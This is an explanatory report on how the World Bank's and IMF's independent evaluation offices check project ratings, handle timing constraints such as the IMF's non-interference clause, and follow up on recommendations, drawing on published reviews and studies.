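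Suppose reviewers downgrade 34 of 100 projects. The other figures in this example are invented. Staff rate 85 of the projects as successful, 12 of the downgrades change a rating from successful to unsuccessful, and reviewers upgrade none. The IEG then counts 73 successes, so the gap between the two success rates is 12 percentage points. The other 22 downgrades do not affect the gap. A director who saw only the gap would greatly underestimate how often the reviewers disagreed with staff.

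A downgrade also doesn't necessarily mean that a project went badly. The evaluators read the reviewers' reasons for downgrading a random sample of 105 projects, and in 70 percent of them, weak or missing evidence had contributed to the lower rating. At that rate, it would have contributed to about 24 of the 34 downgrades in the example. Reviewers may have had other reasons too, but a low rating can mean either that the roads did little for farmers or that nobody measured whether they helped. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group thought that many users of the ratings didn't realize this.

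These figures are more than ten years old, and the Bank's management and its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) have been reforming the system since the financial year 2025. More recent changes in the ratings are also hard to interpret. In its annual results report for 2024, the IEG said that the pandemic, the food and energy crises that followed, and the Bank's growing emphasis on poor and conflict-affected countries had affected outcomes.

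A shift of projects toward countries where fewer succeed can lower the average success rate even if no team does worse. If 85 percent of projects succeed in stable countries and 70 percent in countries at war, moving a fifth of all projects from stable countries to countries at war lowers the overall rate by 3 percentage points. For its 2025 report, the IEG planned to separate this effect from changes in how well similar projects did.

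### What can a reviewer find without leaving the office?

Suppose the team on the road project reports that the average trip to market has fallen from 90 minutes to 60. A reviewer can check whether anyone measured the trip before the work began, and whether the 60 minutes comes from all the roads or only the best one. The reviewer can also ask whether something else, such as a new bus service, might explain the change. But if the contractor who did the survey made up the 60-minute figure, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the report.

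The desk review therefore mostly tests whether the staff's conclusion follows from their own data, which is the second of the four depths of review. The interview adds some information that isn't in the report, but the person interviewed led the project and has an interest in its rating.

Even in a review of this depth, evaluators find many faults. An earlier study for the IEG examined a representative sample of investment projects that closed in 2012 and found that, in most completion reports, staff made no effort to rule out other explanations for the results. Among the reports with at least some evidence on outcomes, 58 percent only compared figures from before and after the project. Without a comparison group, they could not show whether the same change would have happened without the Bank's help.

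The reviewers can also see that the measurements behind the ratings are often poor. They rated the quality of monitoring as substantial or high in only about 30 percent of investment projects, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. When the evidence is inadequate, they lower the project's rating. This gives teams a reason to collect better evidence next time, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took at the start.

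Nobody at the World Bank systematically checked whether the numbers were true. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group wrote that auditing the data was outside the scope of both the desk reviews and the deeper assessments. Staff in several parts of the Bank gave the evaluators examples of inaccurate data. The evaluators didn't know how many project teams checked their own figures, but they found that teams that did tended to have better monitoring.

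### The Doing Business rankings

The trouble over the *Doing Business* rankings shows what can happen when evaluators don't routinely trace numbers to their source. The Bank published them almost every year to compare how easily firms could operate in different countries. Its researchers asked lawyers, accountants and officials how long it took to register a company, for example, or what it cost to enforce a contract. The IEG did not validate each edition because the rankings were a publication, not a lending project.

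The IEG did evaluate the method in 2008. It was concerned that some of the data relied on very few informants, and recommended that the Bank find more, disclose how many it had used for each indicator, and publish any corrections to the data.

The problem came to light in June 2020, when people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank stopped publication that August and began a series of reviews. The law firm WilmerHale reported to the Board in 2021, and the Bank then ended the rankings for good. The IEG published another evaluation in 2022, but it dealt with how the Bank and its clients had used the indicators in designing reforms.

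The evaluators of 2008 could not have caught the tampering, since the editions in question appeared about a decade later. But a similar evaluation in 2018 might well have missed it. Suppose five lawyers say it takes 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30 days to register a company, and the Bank publishes the median, 25. An evaluator of the method would ask whether five lawyers are enough, whether they know about small firms as well as large ones, and whether the median is the right summary. If somebody changes the 30 to 19 before publication, the median falls to 22, which is as believable as 25, and the answers to the evaluator's questions stay the same.

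To catch the change, somebody would have to compare the published figure with the lawyers' original answers, or check a log of who had altered the database and when. Auditors do this routinely. They don't need to know much about company law, and tracing just a random sample of entries would give them a decent chance of finding widespread tampering. They could easily miss a few changes to one country's figures, so the Bank would still depend on staff willing to report them. Publishing corrections, as the IEG had recommended, wouldn't have exposed a number that someone changed before it first appeared.

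Project ratings have the same weakness. If a team changed a few figures in its completion report to make the project look better, and kept them consistent with each other, a desk reviewer would have little chance of noticing.

### What happened when evaluators went to look

The deeper assessments let the Bank check its desk reviews. Kilby and Michaelowa, economists outside the Bank, used the IEG's public database to compare the two. They grouped the six grades into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and found that the deeper assessment had reversed the earlier verdict for 16 percent of 1,590 projects.

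Evaluators overturned 14.6 percent of staff's satisfactory ratings and 15.4 percent of the unsatisfactory ones. Because 79 percent of the reassessed projects had started out as satisfactory, more were downgraded than upgraded. For every 100 projects, about 12 would drop to unsatisfactory and about 3 would rise, lowering the success rate by about 9 points to roughly 70 percent. Since satisfactory ratings were no more likely to be overturned than unsatisfactory ones, the earlier ratings look unreliable rather than systematically flattering.

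These numbers don't measure exactly how often desk reviewers are wrong. Before 1995 the database mostly recorded the staff's own ratings, so part of the sample compares the evaluators with the staff rather than with the IEG's reviewers. The evaluators also reassessed projects later, typically after two years, and a road that was in good condition when the project closed may have deteriorated by then.

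The IEG didn't choose the projects at random either. Kilby and Michaelowa followed 5,155 projects and estimated what made the IEG more likely to select one at any given time after its completion report. A satisfactory rating raised the chance by 48 percent, and a completion report that reviewers considered poor roughly doubled it. The chance was 15 percent lower for projects whose reports were finished in June, when the Bank's financial year ends and a backlog builds up. Projects in countries with many tourists were also more likely to be selected, after allowing for population, income and the other factors.

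Choosing projects with poor reports makes sense if evaluators want to correct mistakes, and choosing successful projects may teach them what to repeat. But a team with a badly rated project in a country few people want to visit had less reason to expect an evaluation. Because the sample contained so many doubtful reports, the reversal rate for an ordinary project may have been lower than 16 percent.

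The Independent Evaluation Group discontinued these assessments in 2026. It originally assessed every project, and in 1976 this work took more than 70 percent of its budget. In 1983 it began selecting which projects to assess, and by 1997 it had lowered its target to a quarter of them, partly because the Bank was finishing more projects and partly because the Board and others wanted broader studies. The number of assessments fell from 33 in the financial year 2022, or 14 percent of Bank projects, to 6 in 2025.

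Field-based "cluster evaluations" have replaced the old assessments. Evaluators visit several similar projects and trace how each one led to its results. The first two evaluations were to cover loans that countries can draw on after a natural disaster and the International Finance Corporation's work on climate change. The Bank may well learn more from these evaluations about why projects succeed than it did from the old assessments. But unless the evaluators also rate each project again and compare their rating with the desk review's, the Bank will no longer know how often its desk reviewers rate projects wrongly.

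### Does politics influence the ratings?

A good rating can help a borrowing government, and few people will notice the favour. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) suggest in *Strategic Evaluations* that the Bank might use favourable evaluations to keep countries that had helped to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a rival led by China. Other researchers had already linked geopolitics to the Bank's choice of borrowers, so it was reasonable to check whether geopolitics affected the evaluators too.

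Kilby and Michaelowa tested seven signs of a borrower's political importance, including aid from the United States and other rich countries, voting with them at the United Nations, and holding a seat on the Bank's own Executive Board. They compared projects that had received the same earlier rating, and in their fuller models they also allowed for the country, the year and the type of project. Only a temporary seat on the UN Security Council was reliably associated with the evaluators' ratings. Projects in countries that held one at the time of the deeper assessment were 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points more likely to be rated satisfactory. The effect was concentrated among countries that owed the Bank a lot of money.

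The result isn't absurd, because Security Council members vote on matters that the Bank's largest shareholders care about, but it is fairly weak evidence of political bias. If none of the seven signs mattered and they were independent, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level (1 − 0.95⁷). The researchers also left out assessments from the financial year 2002 after a graph showed that that year didn't fit the pattern. They thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 might have contributed, but could not explain why the attacks would have led to harsher ratings for Security Council members.

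Their findings on delay suggest that borrowers can influence when an assessment comes out. When evaluators changed a rating, the assessment came out about a year later on average than when they confirmed it. If the borrower had recently held a seat on the Bank's Executive Board, downgrades took even longer and upgrades came out faster. The Board seat made no reliable difference to the rating itself. A government might be able to delay a downgrade by dragging out its comments on a draft it disliked, which would not require anyone at the IEG to change a judgement.

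The study's null results are probably more valuable to the Bank's directors than its positive one. The United States has more votes than any other member, yet neither its aid nor its military support for a borrower clearly affected the evaluators' conclusions. But the study tests only the deeper assessments. Staff might still have been generous to an important borrower in the first rating, which the researchers held constant.

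### What do staff do when they know someone will check?

*Behind the Mirror* draws on interviews with 110 managers and staff across the World Bank Group, as well as focus groups and workshops. The evaluators who wrote it had a conflict of interest, because their office, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), had helped design the self-evaluation system and checked the ratings. They acknowledged that the IEG shared responsibility for the system's faults, and much of what they reported was unflattering to the IEG.

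They concluded that the check kept staff more honest. Their evidence included the Bank's studies and advisory work, which the IEG did not validate. Staff reported that 92 percent of this work had achieved its objectives satisfactorily, and they were also more likely to file these reports late. The comparison is imperfect, because it may be easier to write a useful study than to build a useful road, but a true success rate of 92 percent would still be surprising.

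But staff also wrote their reports with the reviewer in mind. Some left out critical issues or presented the evidence selectively to defend the rating they wanted. One staff member said that team leaders were "not fully candid, for fear that IEG will pick up on something". This particularly harms desk reviews, because reviewers get most of their information about a project from the person who is holding back. Admitting a mistake gives the reviewer grounds to lower the rating, and a team leader who leaves it out may never be caught.

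Managers put pressure on their staff over two numbers that the Bank tracked prominently: the share of projects rated at least moderately satisfactory, and the gap between the staff's ratings and the IEG's. A narrow gap is poor evidence that staff have become more candid, because a manager can narrow it by getting teams to assess their work more honestly or by guessing what the IEG will say. Some managers advised staff writing the assessments to propose a lower rating than the team thought was right, to avoid a downgrade. If everyone guessed the IEG's ratings perfectly, the gap would disappear without anyone having learned more about the projects.

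Many staff also thought the ratings were unfair because they punished projects that tried something new or pursued aims that are hard to measure, such as social cohesion. A team that changed course for a good reason could still be judged against objectives set years before, because formally revising a project was slow. Teams also took a poor rating as a verdict on their own work, although the Bank meant the ratings to show how its projects were doing overall. Their reaction was understandable, since their names were on the projects and their managers were watching the ratings.

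Staff focused so much on the score that they made little use of the rest of the report. In a survey of team leaders for an earlier evaluation by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), only 23 percent said they relied on completion reports to a substantial or very large extent when preparing a new project. About half said the same of documents from the borrower and of the Bank's analytical work. Consultants wrote many of the reports, and what they learned often left with them. In a blog post about its study *Learning from Evaluation*, IEG said the reports cost millions of dollars a year to write and called the resulting organizational learning disappointing.

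The outside panel that reviewed the IEG in 2015 went further and called the whole system "broken". That seems too harsh if we judge the system by what the Board needs from it. Directors get a rating for every lending project, on one scale, from people who don't answer to the managers responsible. No other source would give them this, and the check is cheap, at about $16,000 per validation in the IEG's planned spending for the financial year 2026. The panel's criticism is much more convincing on learning, because attaching a public grade to every admission of failure discourages staff from being candid.

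The Bank could make the ratings more trustworthy without going back to visiting every project. If the IEG chose 30 finished projects at random each year, sent evaluators to check the main figures on the ground and rated the projects again, every team would face some chance of a visit. In 2011 a deeper assessment took six weeks of staff time on average, so 30 of them would occupy about four people for a year. If such checks would reverse 15 percent of all ratings, three years of visits would be enough to estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points. Directors would then know roughly how far to trust the other 270 or so ratings each year.

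## How soon can the evaluators look, and how long do they take?

The World Bank's reviewers rate a project after it has closed, too late to change how the money was spent. The IMF's evaluators usually arrive late too. Their studies take about two years, and under the terms of reference the IEO should "avoid interfering with operational activities, including current programs". De las Casas and Pedraglio found nothing like this non-interference clause at the six other evaluation offices they studied, including the World Bank's.

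### Why have such a clause?

The Board adopted the clause in 2000 to protect loan negotiations. Suppose IMF staff want a government to cut its budget deficit to 3 percent of national income, and the finance minister insists on 5. That week, the IEO publishes a finding that the staff's earlier forecasts for the country underestimated the harm from budget cuts. The minister will cite it at the next meeting. Investors who were willing to keep lending because the IMF had vouched for the program may sell the country's bonds instead. That would raise the country's borrowing costs and could cause the program to fail when it would otherwise have worked.

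The report could do this damage even if it were entirely correct. García-Silva and colleagues accept that the clause lets the IMF speak with one voice in sensitive negotiations, and that evaluating the impact of an active loan would clearly interfere.

The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Argentina. In July 2004, the IEO published its evaluation of the IMF's work there. Some managers and staff said the evaluation had delayed negotiations on a new program, according to Collyns and Lamdany in *The IEO's Second Decade*. They wanted a ban on evaluating any country with a current program. Their complaint is weak evidence of harm because their own work was being evaluated, but it does suggest that they noticed the report's effect on the negotiations.

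Evaluators can also come under pressure when their subject is still sensitive. The Bretton Woods Project's *Independence of IMF's evaluation arm questioned* (2006) reports that the first draft of the IEO's evaluation of Argentina emphasized mistakes by IMF staff and management, while the final version emphasized failures by Argentine policymakers. The outside panel that reviewed the IEO in 2006 thought the office had accommodated the sensitivities of management and staff. The panel's report came out only after the IMF had finished its annual review of Argentina's economy.

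A speaker quoted in the IEO's volume on its second decade had a different reason for evaluators to wait. The speaker feared that evaluators who started too early would become an alternative policy department, competing with the staff over what the IMF should do next.

### What counts as current?

Nearly everything the IMF does is current in some sense, because it never stops monitoring its members' economies and a country in serious trouble often moves from one loan to the next. García-Silva and colleagues warn that a broad reading of the clause can therefore prevent or postpone evaluation of the difficult cases that most need it.

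Argentina's 2018 loan shows how long this can last. The program went off track, but the parties did not cancel it until 2020 and did not finish negotiating its successor until 2022. Collyns and Lamdany cite this timetable to explain why the IEO had not yet evaluated the loan. IMF staff reviewed the loan in 2021, before the IEO had evaluated it.

Critics think the delay did harm. In the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over optimism* (2025), the Argentine economist Francisco Cantamutto argues that the IMF kept paying out money until the government lost the 2019 election, although Argentina had not met the conditions for so large a loan. The IEO finished its study of the policy on very large loans in 2024, too late to affect those payments.

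### Brazil, and the stricter readings that followed

When the Board adopted the clause, it said current programs would not be appropriate subjects for evaluation. But it left the wording vague on purpose and expected experience to settle the hard cases. The office's first two evaluations, begun soon afterwards, both covered countries that had IMF programs at the time, including Brazil.

Brazil is a weaker precedent for evaluating a loan while it is running than the later dispute over Greece might suggest. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's *The Role of the IMF in Recent Capital Account Crises* (2002), the evaluators planned to study the program Brazil had agreed to in December 1998. The loan running in 2002 was a different one, which the Board had approved in September 2001. In the IMF's *Brazil—Letter of Intent*, the government asked to cancel that loan early and described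 a new program. Collyns and Lamdany write only that the Board, management and staff did not object to the evaluation at the time.

Even so, the evaluators were working in the conditions that the clause's supporters feared. Foreign money was leaving Brazil in 2002 and its currency was falling, which the IMF attributed to troubles abroad and to doubts about economic policy after a change of government. The IEO completed its report in May 2003. The case therefore shows that evaluators can study a country's past program during a crisis without being stopped, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had published a harsh report at the worst moment.

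The Board became stricter in 2006. The outside panel that year wanted the IEO to evaluate country programs "whether ongoing or not", even if the findings embarrassed the IMF. Most directors disagreed and thought the office should not evaluate current programs and should wait for "a reasonable interval" before examining a country's previous program.

Staff have also cited the clause to oppose studies that were not about a particular loan. In 2009 they argued that evaluating the IMF's performance before the financial crisis could derail its crisis management. The Board unanimously supported the evaluation, and staff later used its conclusions to improve their monitoring of members' economies. When the IEO began evaluating the IMF's response to the crisis in 2012, many directors resisted until the office agreed to leave out the euro area.

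Later panels raised the problem again. Ocampo, Pickford and Rustomjee (2013), in *External Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office*, accepted the principle behind the clause but thought that defining "current operations" too broadly would restrict the office too much. They wanted it to be free to review anything except current loans. The Board responded by changing "programs" to "current programs", which still left room for the dispute over Greece. In 2018 another panel asked the Board to ensure that the clause did not prevent useful evaluations of ongoing work. The Managing Director replied that this would mean reconsidering the IEO's whole mandate, and directors could not agree on new wording.

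De las Casas and Pedraglio suggest that the IMF may no longer need the clause. The officials who designed the IEO expected it to earn trust through its work, and it has now been publishing evaluations for more than twenty years. The Board could also still block publication of a report that threatened to disrupt a negotiation. That is a good argument for letting evaluators start earlier, since it separates studying a loan from publishing a criticism of it. But some risks would remain, because a draft can leak and staff who are negotiating have little time for interviews.

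García-Silva and colleagues would apply the clause more precisely, by considering both the kind of work under evaluation and the question evaluators ask about it. Asking whether a current loan is working is very sensitive, but asking whether a new training program fits the IMF's mandate is not, even if the program has barely begun. This approach would keep the protection for negotiations without extending it to all unfinished work.

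### Where do the 23 months go?

Evaluations are slow even when nobody objects. In its 2025 policy, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office said its evaluations had usually taken about 23 months over the past decade. It now aims for closer to 18 months, and about 12 for narrow topics.

The office mainly blames the breadth of its studies for how long they take. Evaluators who cover many countries have to request more documents and data from staff, and they often hire several consultants whose work they must coordinate. The average evaluation in the past decade had nine background papers and a main report of about 28,000 words. IMF departments also comment on drafts before the Board receives them.

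Most of the proposed time savings come from writing less. The IEO wants to cut background papers to about six and make all its papers shorter. García-Silva and colleagues also suggested limiting each evaluation to six recommendations, so that departments could review it faster.

The 18-month aim fits the size of the office. If each of its three teams finishes an evaluation every 18 months, the office produces two a year. At 23 months each, it would produce about 1.6.

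In 2019 the IEO tried to speed up its work by introducing a shorter format that was supposed to take 9 to 12 months, but by June 2024 it had completed only one such evaluation, on the IMF's cooperation with the World Bank. The pandemic delayed the Board's discussion of it. The new policy adds some pressure, because once the IEO has completed at least two more evaluations, it must report to the Board's Evaluation Committee on how long its evaluations take.

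A two-year evaluation is awkward for the Board because many of the directors who help shape it will have left before they can discuss its findings. A two-year wait may be tolerable for lessons about lending policy, but an AI laboratory could replace its models several times in that period.

### The pandemic as a trial run

In 2024, García-Silva and colleagues recommended that the IEO do "early-stage" evaluations, and the office adopted them in its 2025 policy. Evaluators doing these examine a policy or operation while it is under way or soon after. They judge how well the IMF is carrying it out and what results are likely, but not its final results.

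The clause itself did not change. To avoid breaching it, the IEO sets a cut-off date for each evaluation and does not assess what the IMF does afterwards. The date is usually the day the office sends the Board its draft plan for the evaluation, or shortly after. The IEO can choose a later date after consulting staff, with the chair of the Evaluation Committee mediating if necessary. The evaluators may also use published documents to describe what happened after the cut-off.

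The IEO had already worked in roughly this way during the pandemic. In 2020 it decided to include the IMF's pandemic work in two evaluations, one on technical assistance and training and one on small states. Staff thought this was too early and might interfere with their work. Directors supported the IEO, because evaluations that ignored the pandemic would have been less relevant.

In 2021 the office began a separate evaluation of the IMF's emergency response to the pandemic. The evaluators covered events up to the end of April 2021 and left out ongoing programs. They could examine how quickly the IMF had approved emergency loans, which countries had received them and on what terms. They could not yet know whether the borrowers would repay or how far their economies would recover, because the pandemic was still going on.

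García-Silva and colleagues considered this evaluation a good model because it was useful to the Board and did not interfere with current programs. It is a better model for what to examine than for how quickly to report. The evaluators discussed their emerging findings with directors at an informal meeting in March 2022, eleven months after the cut-off, and expected to publish the report in early 2023, nearly two years after the cut-off. Until publication, that meeting was the directors' main chance to use the findings.

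Such meetings might therefore matter more than an early start. Georgieva later objected that sharing interim findings might commit evaluators to a conclusion too soon. Evaluators at other institutions told de las Casas and Pedraglio that this risk was limited, because everyone understood that early findings were preliminary.

### Evaluating in real time

Real-time evaluators go further and give advice while events are unfolding, so managers can correct mistakes immediately. Aid agencies often use them in humanitarian emergencies. García-Silva and colleagues report that the World Bank's IEG may carry out such evaluations. But when de las Casas and Pedraglio interviewed evaluators at the IEG and five other offices, only those at the African and Asian development banks had experience with real-time evaluation, and they described it as difficult and labor-intensive.

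The clearest World Bank example of speed is therefore an early evaluation, not a real-time one. The IEG reported on the Bank's response to the global financial crisis in 2010 and 2012. The IEO's report on the IMF's response came out in 2014, about six years after the crisis. De las Casas and Pedraglio credit the IEG with being quicker, but they don't identify a decision that its reports changed. They report that boards and managers at other institutions ask for early evaluations and find them useful. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any project turned out better.

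During the pandemic, evaluators at the World Bank and the main regional development banks also helped shape their institutions' responses and offered guidance as events unfolded. The IMF lacks the reporting systems to do the same. It would need to collect information quickly enough for evaluators to notice a problem, and to be able to act on their advice at once.

### What does an early evaluator give up?

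The longer evaluators wait, the more they know about how a decision turned out, but the less chance they have to change it. Suppose the IMF agrees to pay a loan in twelve equal quarterly instalments over three years, and evaluators begin work after six months. If they take 12 months, six instalments remain when they report. Four remain if they take 18 months, and three if they take 23. If they wait until the loan ends, the Board can no longer change any of the payments and can only use the findings in later decisions.

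Evaluators who report halfway through a program can reach the first three depths of review, but they will have only about a year of results to compare with the staff's forecast. If they persuade the Board to stop paying, nobody will find out whether the original program would have worked.

Successful early advice also makes the later evaluation less independent. De las Casas and Pedraglio warn that an office that helped design an operation becomes a biased observer of it. The same problem arises if evaluators persuade the IMF to change a loan and then have to judge the result. The IEO could give the second evaluation to people who took no part in the first, but with only three teams it would probably have to rely heavily on outsiders.

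## Do boards and managers act on the findings?

The IEO can publish a finding that management dislikes, but can't make anyone act on it. The Executive Board decides which recommendations to endorse, and management then proposes what the staff will do about them.

### From recommendation to action

In 2024 the IEO finished an evaluation of how the IMF had taken on new policy areas, such as climate change. Among other things, the IEO recommended that the IMF be clearer about how its surveillance should deal with these areas. Management agreed, so the case shows how the procedure works when nobody resists.

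The Managing Director first responds to each recommendation in writing. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (June 3, 2024), Georgieva fully endorsed the recommendation on surveillance. Staff can also comment on the evaluators' more detailed suggestions.

Executive directors then circulate their own statements, which IMF staff use to draft a "summing up" of the Board's position before the Board meets. The evaluators can comment on the draft before and after the meeting, and directors can still change their minds during the discussion, which took place on June 10 in this case. Only recommendations that the Board endorses in the final summing up lead to formal follow-up.

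Management then has six months to produce a Management Implementation Plan, which lists actions, deadlines and estimated costs. The evaluators tell the Board's Evaluation Committee how well the plan matches their recommendations, and the committee can ask for changes. The full Board usually approves the plan without meeting, by letting a deadline for objections pass.

To address the recommendation on surveillance, staff updated the guidance note that country teams use when they review an economy, finishing in June 2025. In October, the Office of Internal Audit classified the action as closed in the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025). The Board endorsed that assessment in November, 17 months after it discussed the evaluation.

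The IMF has acted more slowly on other recommendations. The IEO finished its study of very large loans in 2024, but the Board did not approve management's plan until late July 2025. The auditors postponed their first check of that plan until the next annual report. The Board discussed the evaluation of fiscal advice in December 2025, and staff were still writing the plan for that evaluation in mid-April 2026, according to the IEO.

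### What happens when a director says nothing?

*Gaining Traction*, Bal Gündüz's chapter in the IEO's volume on its second decade, describes the IMF's "rule of silence", under which a director who doesn't comment on a recommendation counts as supporting the Managing Director's position on it.

In an invented example, ten directors each have one vote. Four support a recommendation in their statements, two oppose it and four don't mention it.

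| How the Board counts the directors | For the recommendation | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| It counts only those who commented | 4 | 2 |
| Silence supports a Managing Director who opposes the recommendation | 4 | 6 |
| Silence supports a Managing Director who favours it | 8 | 2 |

No director changes position between the second row and the third, but the recommendation fails in one and passes easily in the other. Real directors have unequal votes and mostly decide by consensus, so the effect would rarely be this clear. It is also unclear how often directors' silence has determined whether a recommendation passed.

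One practical argument for the rule is that directors have too many papers to comment on everything, and the Managing Director usually knows better than they do what a change would cost. But in an evaluation, the rule favors the person whose institution the evaluators have just criticized. The Board could remove this advantage, without giving anyone more to write, by treating silent directors as undecided.

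Even when directors comment, outsiders may struggle to tell what they decided. In July 2024 the Board discussed a proposal that the IEO work more closely with evaluators at other institutions. According to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), many directors saw potential in joint evaluations, while some others were skeptical. A later paper, *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations From The 2024 External Evaluation*, lists the proposal as a recommendation that the Board did not endorse.

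### How much do the Board and management accept?

Bal Gündüz examined 75 recommendations from 16 evaluations that the IEO completed between 2011 and 2021. The Board fully endorsed 56 of them, endorsed 15 with qualifications and rejected 4.

Three of the four rejections concerned a 2012 evaluation of the IMF's views on countries' foreign currency reserves. Lagarde wrote that most of the evaluators' recommendations were "remarkably congruent" with what the IMF was already doing, and directors decided that existing policies covered these three. The Board also turned down some detailed suggestions on their merits. For example, the 2011 evaluation of the IMF's warnings before the financial crisis suggested that staff might issue their reports on individual economies without the Board's endorsement, but directors did not agree to give up that power. They also did not endorse the advice to err more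 often on the side of emphasizing risks, because a number of them feared false alarms.

Evaluators aren't necessarily influential just because the Board rejects few of their recommendations. Those who want to be heard may recommend only what they expect the Board to accept. Bal Gündüz argues that the IEO shouldn't treat endorsement as a measure of success, since part of its job is to deliver uncomfortable messages.

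Management's plans for these 16 evaluations contained 185 actions. When the auditors reported in 2022, staff had completed 128 of them, or 69 percent. Many of the unfinished actions came from recent evaluations, so the final share will be higher.

Some of the older actions had stalled, however, and new plans were adding actions faster than staff could finish the old ones. In 2019 the Board approved a scheme for sorting the backlog, and the auditors applied it to 24 actions. In 2020 the Board retired 15 of these, kept one under review for five more annual reports, and told staff to rewrite the other eight. It called most of the retired actions highly relevant, but other work had superseded many of them. In early 2022 the Board approved 22 new actions to replace those eight.

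The backlog has shrunk since then. The auditors reviewed 95 actions in the report described by the IMF (2023) and 48 in the 2025 report. Staff completed 54 percent of the actions in the 2024 report and 50 percent of those in the 2025 report, compared with an average of 35 percent over the seven reports up to 2024. Of the 24 actions still open after the 2025 report, 16 had missed their deadlines.

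### What does a completed action prove?

A completed action usually shows only that staff produced the paper, tool or procedure they had promised. Staff have produced the new guidance note on surveillance, for instance, but nobody has yet shown that it has improved country teams' advice. The auditors write in a footnote to their 2025 report that they do not assess whether management's actions are effective. They leave that to the IEO, which may publish a follow-up study on a topic after about ten years. These studies contain no recommendations, and the Board discusses them only informally.

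The auditors also count an action as closed if staff never carried it out but there is a proper justification for closing it. Two cases from the 2025 report show how much judgement this can involve.

The first concerns how long mission chiefs, the economists who lead the IMF's work on a country, stay in the job. Evaluators had complained that frequent changes disrupted the IMF's relationships with governments. Management adopted a target of three years on average, but progress was poor. In 2024 staff told the Board that this target oversimplified the role of tenure, and proposed an additional measure under which at least 80 percent of assignments should last two years or more. If every mission chief left after exactly two years, the IMF would fully meet the new measure but miss the old target by a year. The auditors closed the action. Directors broadly shared the IEO's concern that the new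 measure might not ensure enough continuity, but broadly endorsed the auditors' assessment at the same meeting.

The second concerns confidential information that governments give to the IMF. Staff had promised to survey directors' offices about how country teams handled this information, and to assess progress in a planned 2025 review of surveillance. The surveys found that most respondents were satisfied, although the response rate fell from 83 percent in 2021 to 48 percent in 2023. The IMF then cancelled the review. The auditors suggested closing the action anyway because staff had completed most of it.

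Completion rates also leave out whatever management never promised to do. Staff carried out all five actions planned after the evaluation of currency reserves, but the Board had rejected three of the evaluation's recommendations. Staff completed about 80 percent of the actions on Greece, Ireland and Portugal within two years, but the Board had never committed anyone to the procedures the evaluators wanted as a guard against political intervention.

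Bal Gündüz tried to measure how much less ambitious management's plans were than the recommendations they answered. She rated every recommendation and every planned action by how deeply it would change the IMF. Most recommendations called for deep change, while management's actions were more often moderate or shallow. The ratings are her own judgements, published by the office whose advice she was rating. She also rated the plans as written, and many only promise a policy paper. The policy that eventually results can go further than the plan suggests, or less far.

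### An evaluation that helped to change a policy

In 2020 the IEO evaluated the IMF's advice on capital flows, the money that investors move into and out of countries. A sudden inflow can push up a country's currency and fuel a lending boom, and a sudden outflow can cause a crisis. In 2012 the IMF had adopted an "Institutional View" on when governments should restrict these flows. The evaluators found gaps in it and recommended an update.

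In 2022 the Board adopted a revised version that allows some restrictions on inflows before a surge begins, which the evaluators had argued could be justified. Staff also carried out the rest of the plan unusually quickly, even though the pandemic was taking up much of their time. Bal Gündüz estimated that, after adjusting for difficulty, staff completed these actions significantly faster than those from other evaluations.

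The IEO probably deserves some of the credit for the revised policy, because it had recommended a fairly specific change and the IMF adopted much of it within two years. But management's plans often rely on policy reviews that staff had already scheduled, and economists inside and outside the IMF had been debating capital controls for years. The Board might have revised the policy without the evaluation, perhaps later or less extensively.

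The evaluators didn't get everything they wanted. Anton Korinek, Jonathan Ostry and Prakash Loungani, two of whom had worked on the evaluation, wrote in 2022 that the revision contained welcome fixes but the IMF still needed a major rethink. They argued this in an opinion piece because the IEO has no formal role when staff draft a new policy or the Board discusses it.

The IMF has been slow to carry out smaller promises from the same plan. Staff had agreed to publish, by the end of 2021, indices showing how open countries are to capital flows. Four years later the first indices were ready but unpublished, and the IMF had dropped the more detailed ones to save money.

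### Four outside reviews of the IEO's influence

The Board appointed outside panels to review the IEO in 2006, 2013, 2018 and 2024. Each panel found that the IEO's evaluations had too little effect, but the panels disagreed about what to change.

In 2006 the IMF had no formal system for following up on recommendations. A panel led by Karin Lissakers, a former US executive director, said, "Unless Management initiates follow-up, nothing happens." The Board responded in 2007 by requiring implementation plans and regular progress reports.

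However, the same department helped prepare the plans and wrote the progress reports, so management was largely assessing its own work. In 2013, Ocampo and colleagues objected to this conflict of interest and to management's long delays in producing plans, which they wanted within one to three months. The Board allowed six months, and the Office of Internal Audit took over the progress reports in 2014. This was an improvement because the auditors aren't responsible for the work they check. But they report directly to the Managing Director, so the Board still learns about management's progress from people who work for management.

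By 2018 the system was running, but a panel led by Donald Kaberuka found that the IEO had limited influence and the follow-up was becoming a bureaucratic routine. Too many actions had been open for too long. A Board committee discussed the progress reports, but the managers responsible for late actions didn't have to attend and explain the delays. The panel called for a "reboot" by everyone involved. All three of its members were former IMF executive directors, alternate directors or governors, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018).

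Lagarde replied that the IEO's work had been highly relevant and that she was ready to improve implementation of the recommendations the Board had endorsed. The Bretton Woods Project thought neither she nor the Board was convinced by the panel's recommendations. Still, the Board soon dealt with the backlog, and since 2020 it has discussed the progress reports in formal meetings.

García-Silva and colleagues found in 2024 that follow-up had improved but was still too bureaucratic. They thought the Board and staff still lacked a sense of ownership. They wanted management to explain delays to the Board in writing, and the IEO to have a formal say on whether management's plans matched its recommendations. They also wanted the Managing Director's policy agenda, which goes to ministers, to mention progress. An earlier panel had proposed that the Managing Director report to ministers on pending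 recommendations, but the Board refused.

In her response, Georgieva promised to continue a strong and constructive relationship with the IEO. Directors supported letting the IEO issue statements when the Board considers management's plans and progress reports, and generally agreed that management could make a statement too.

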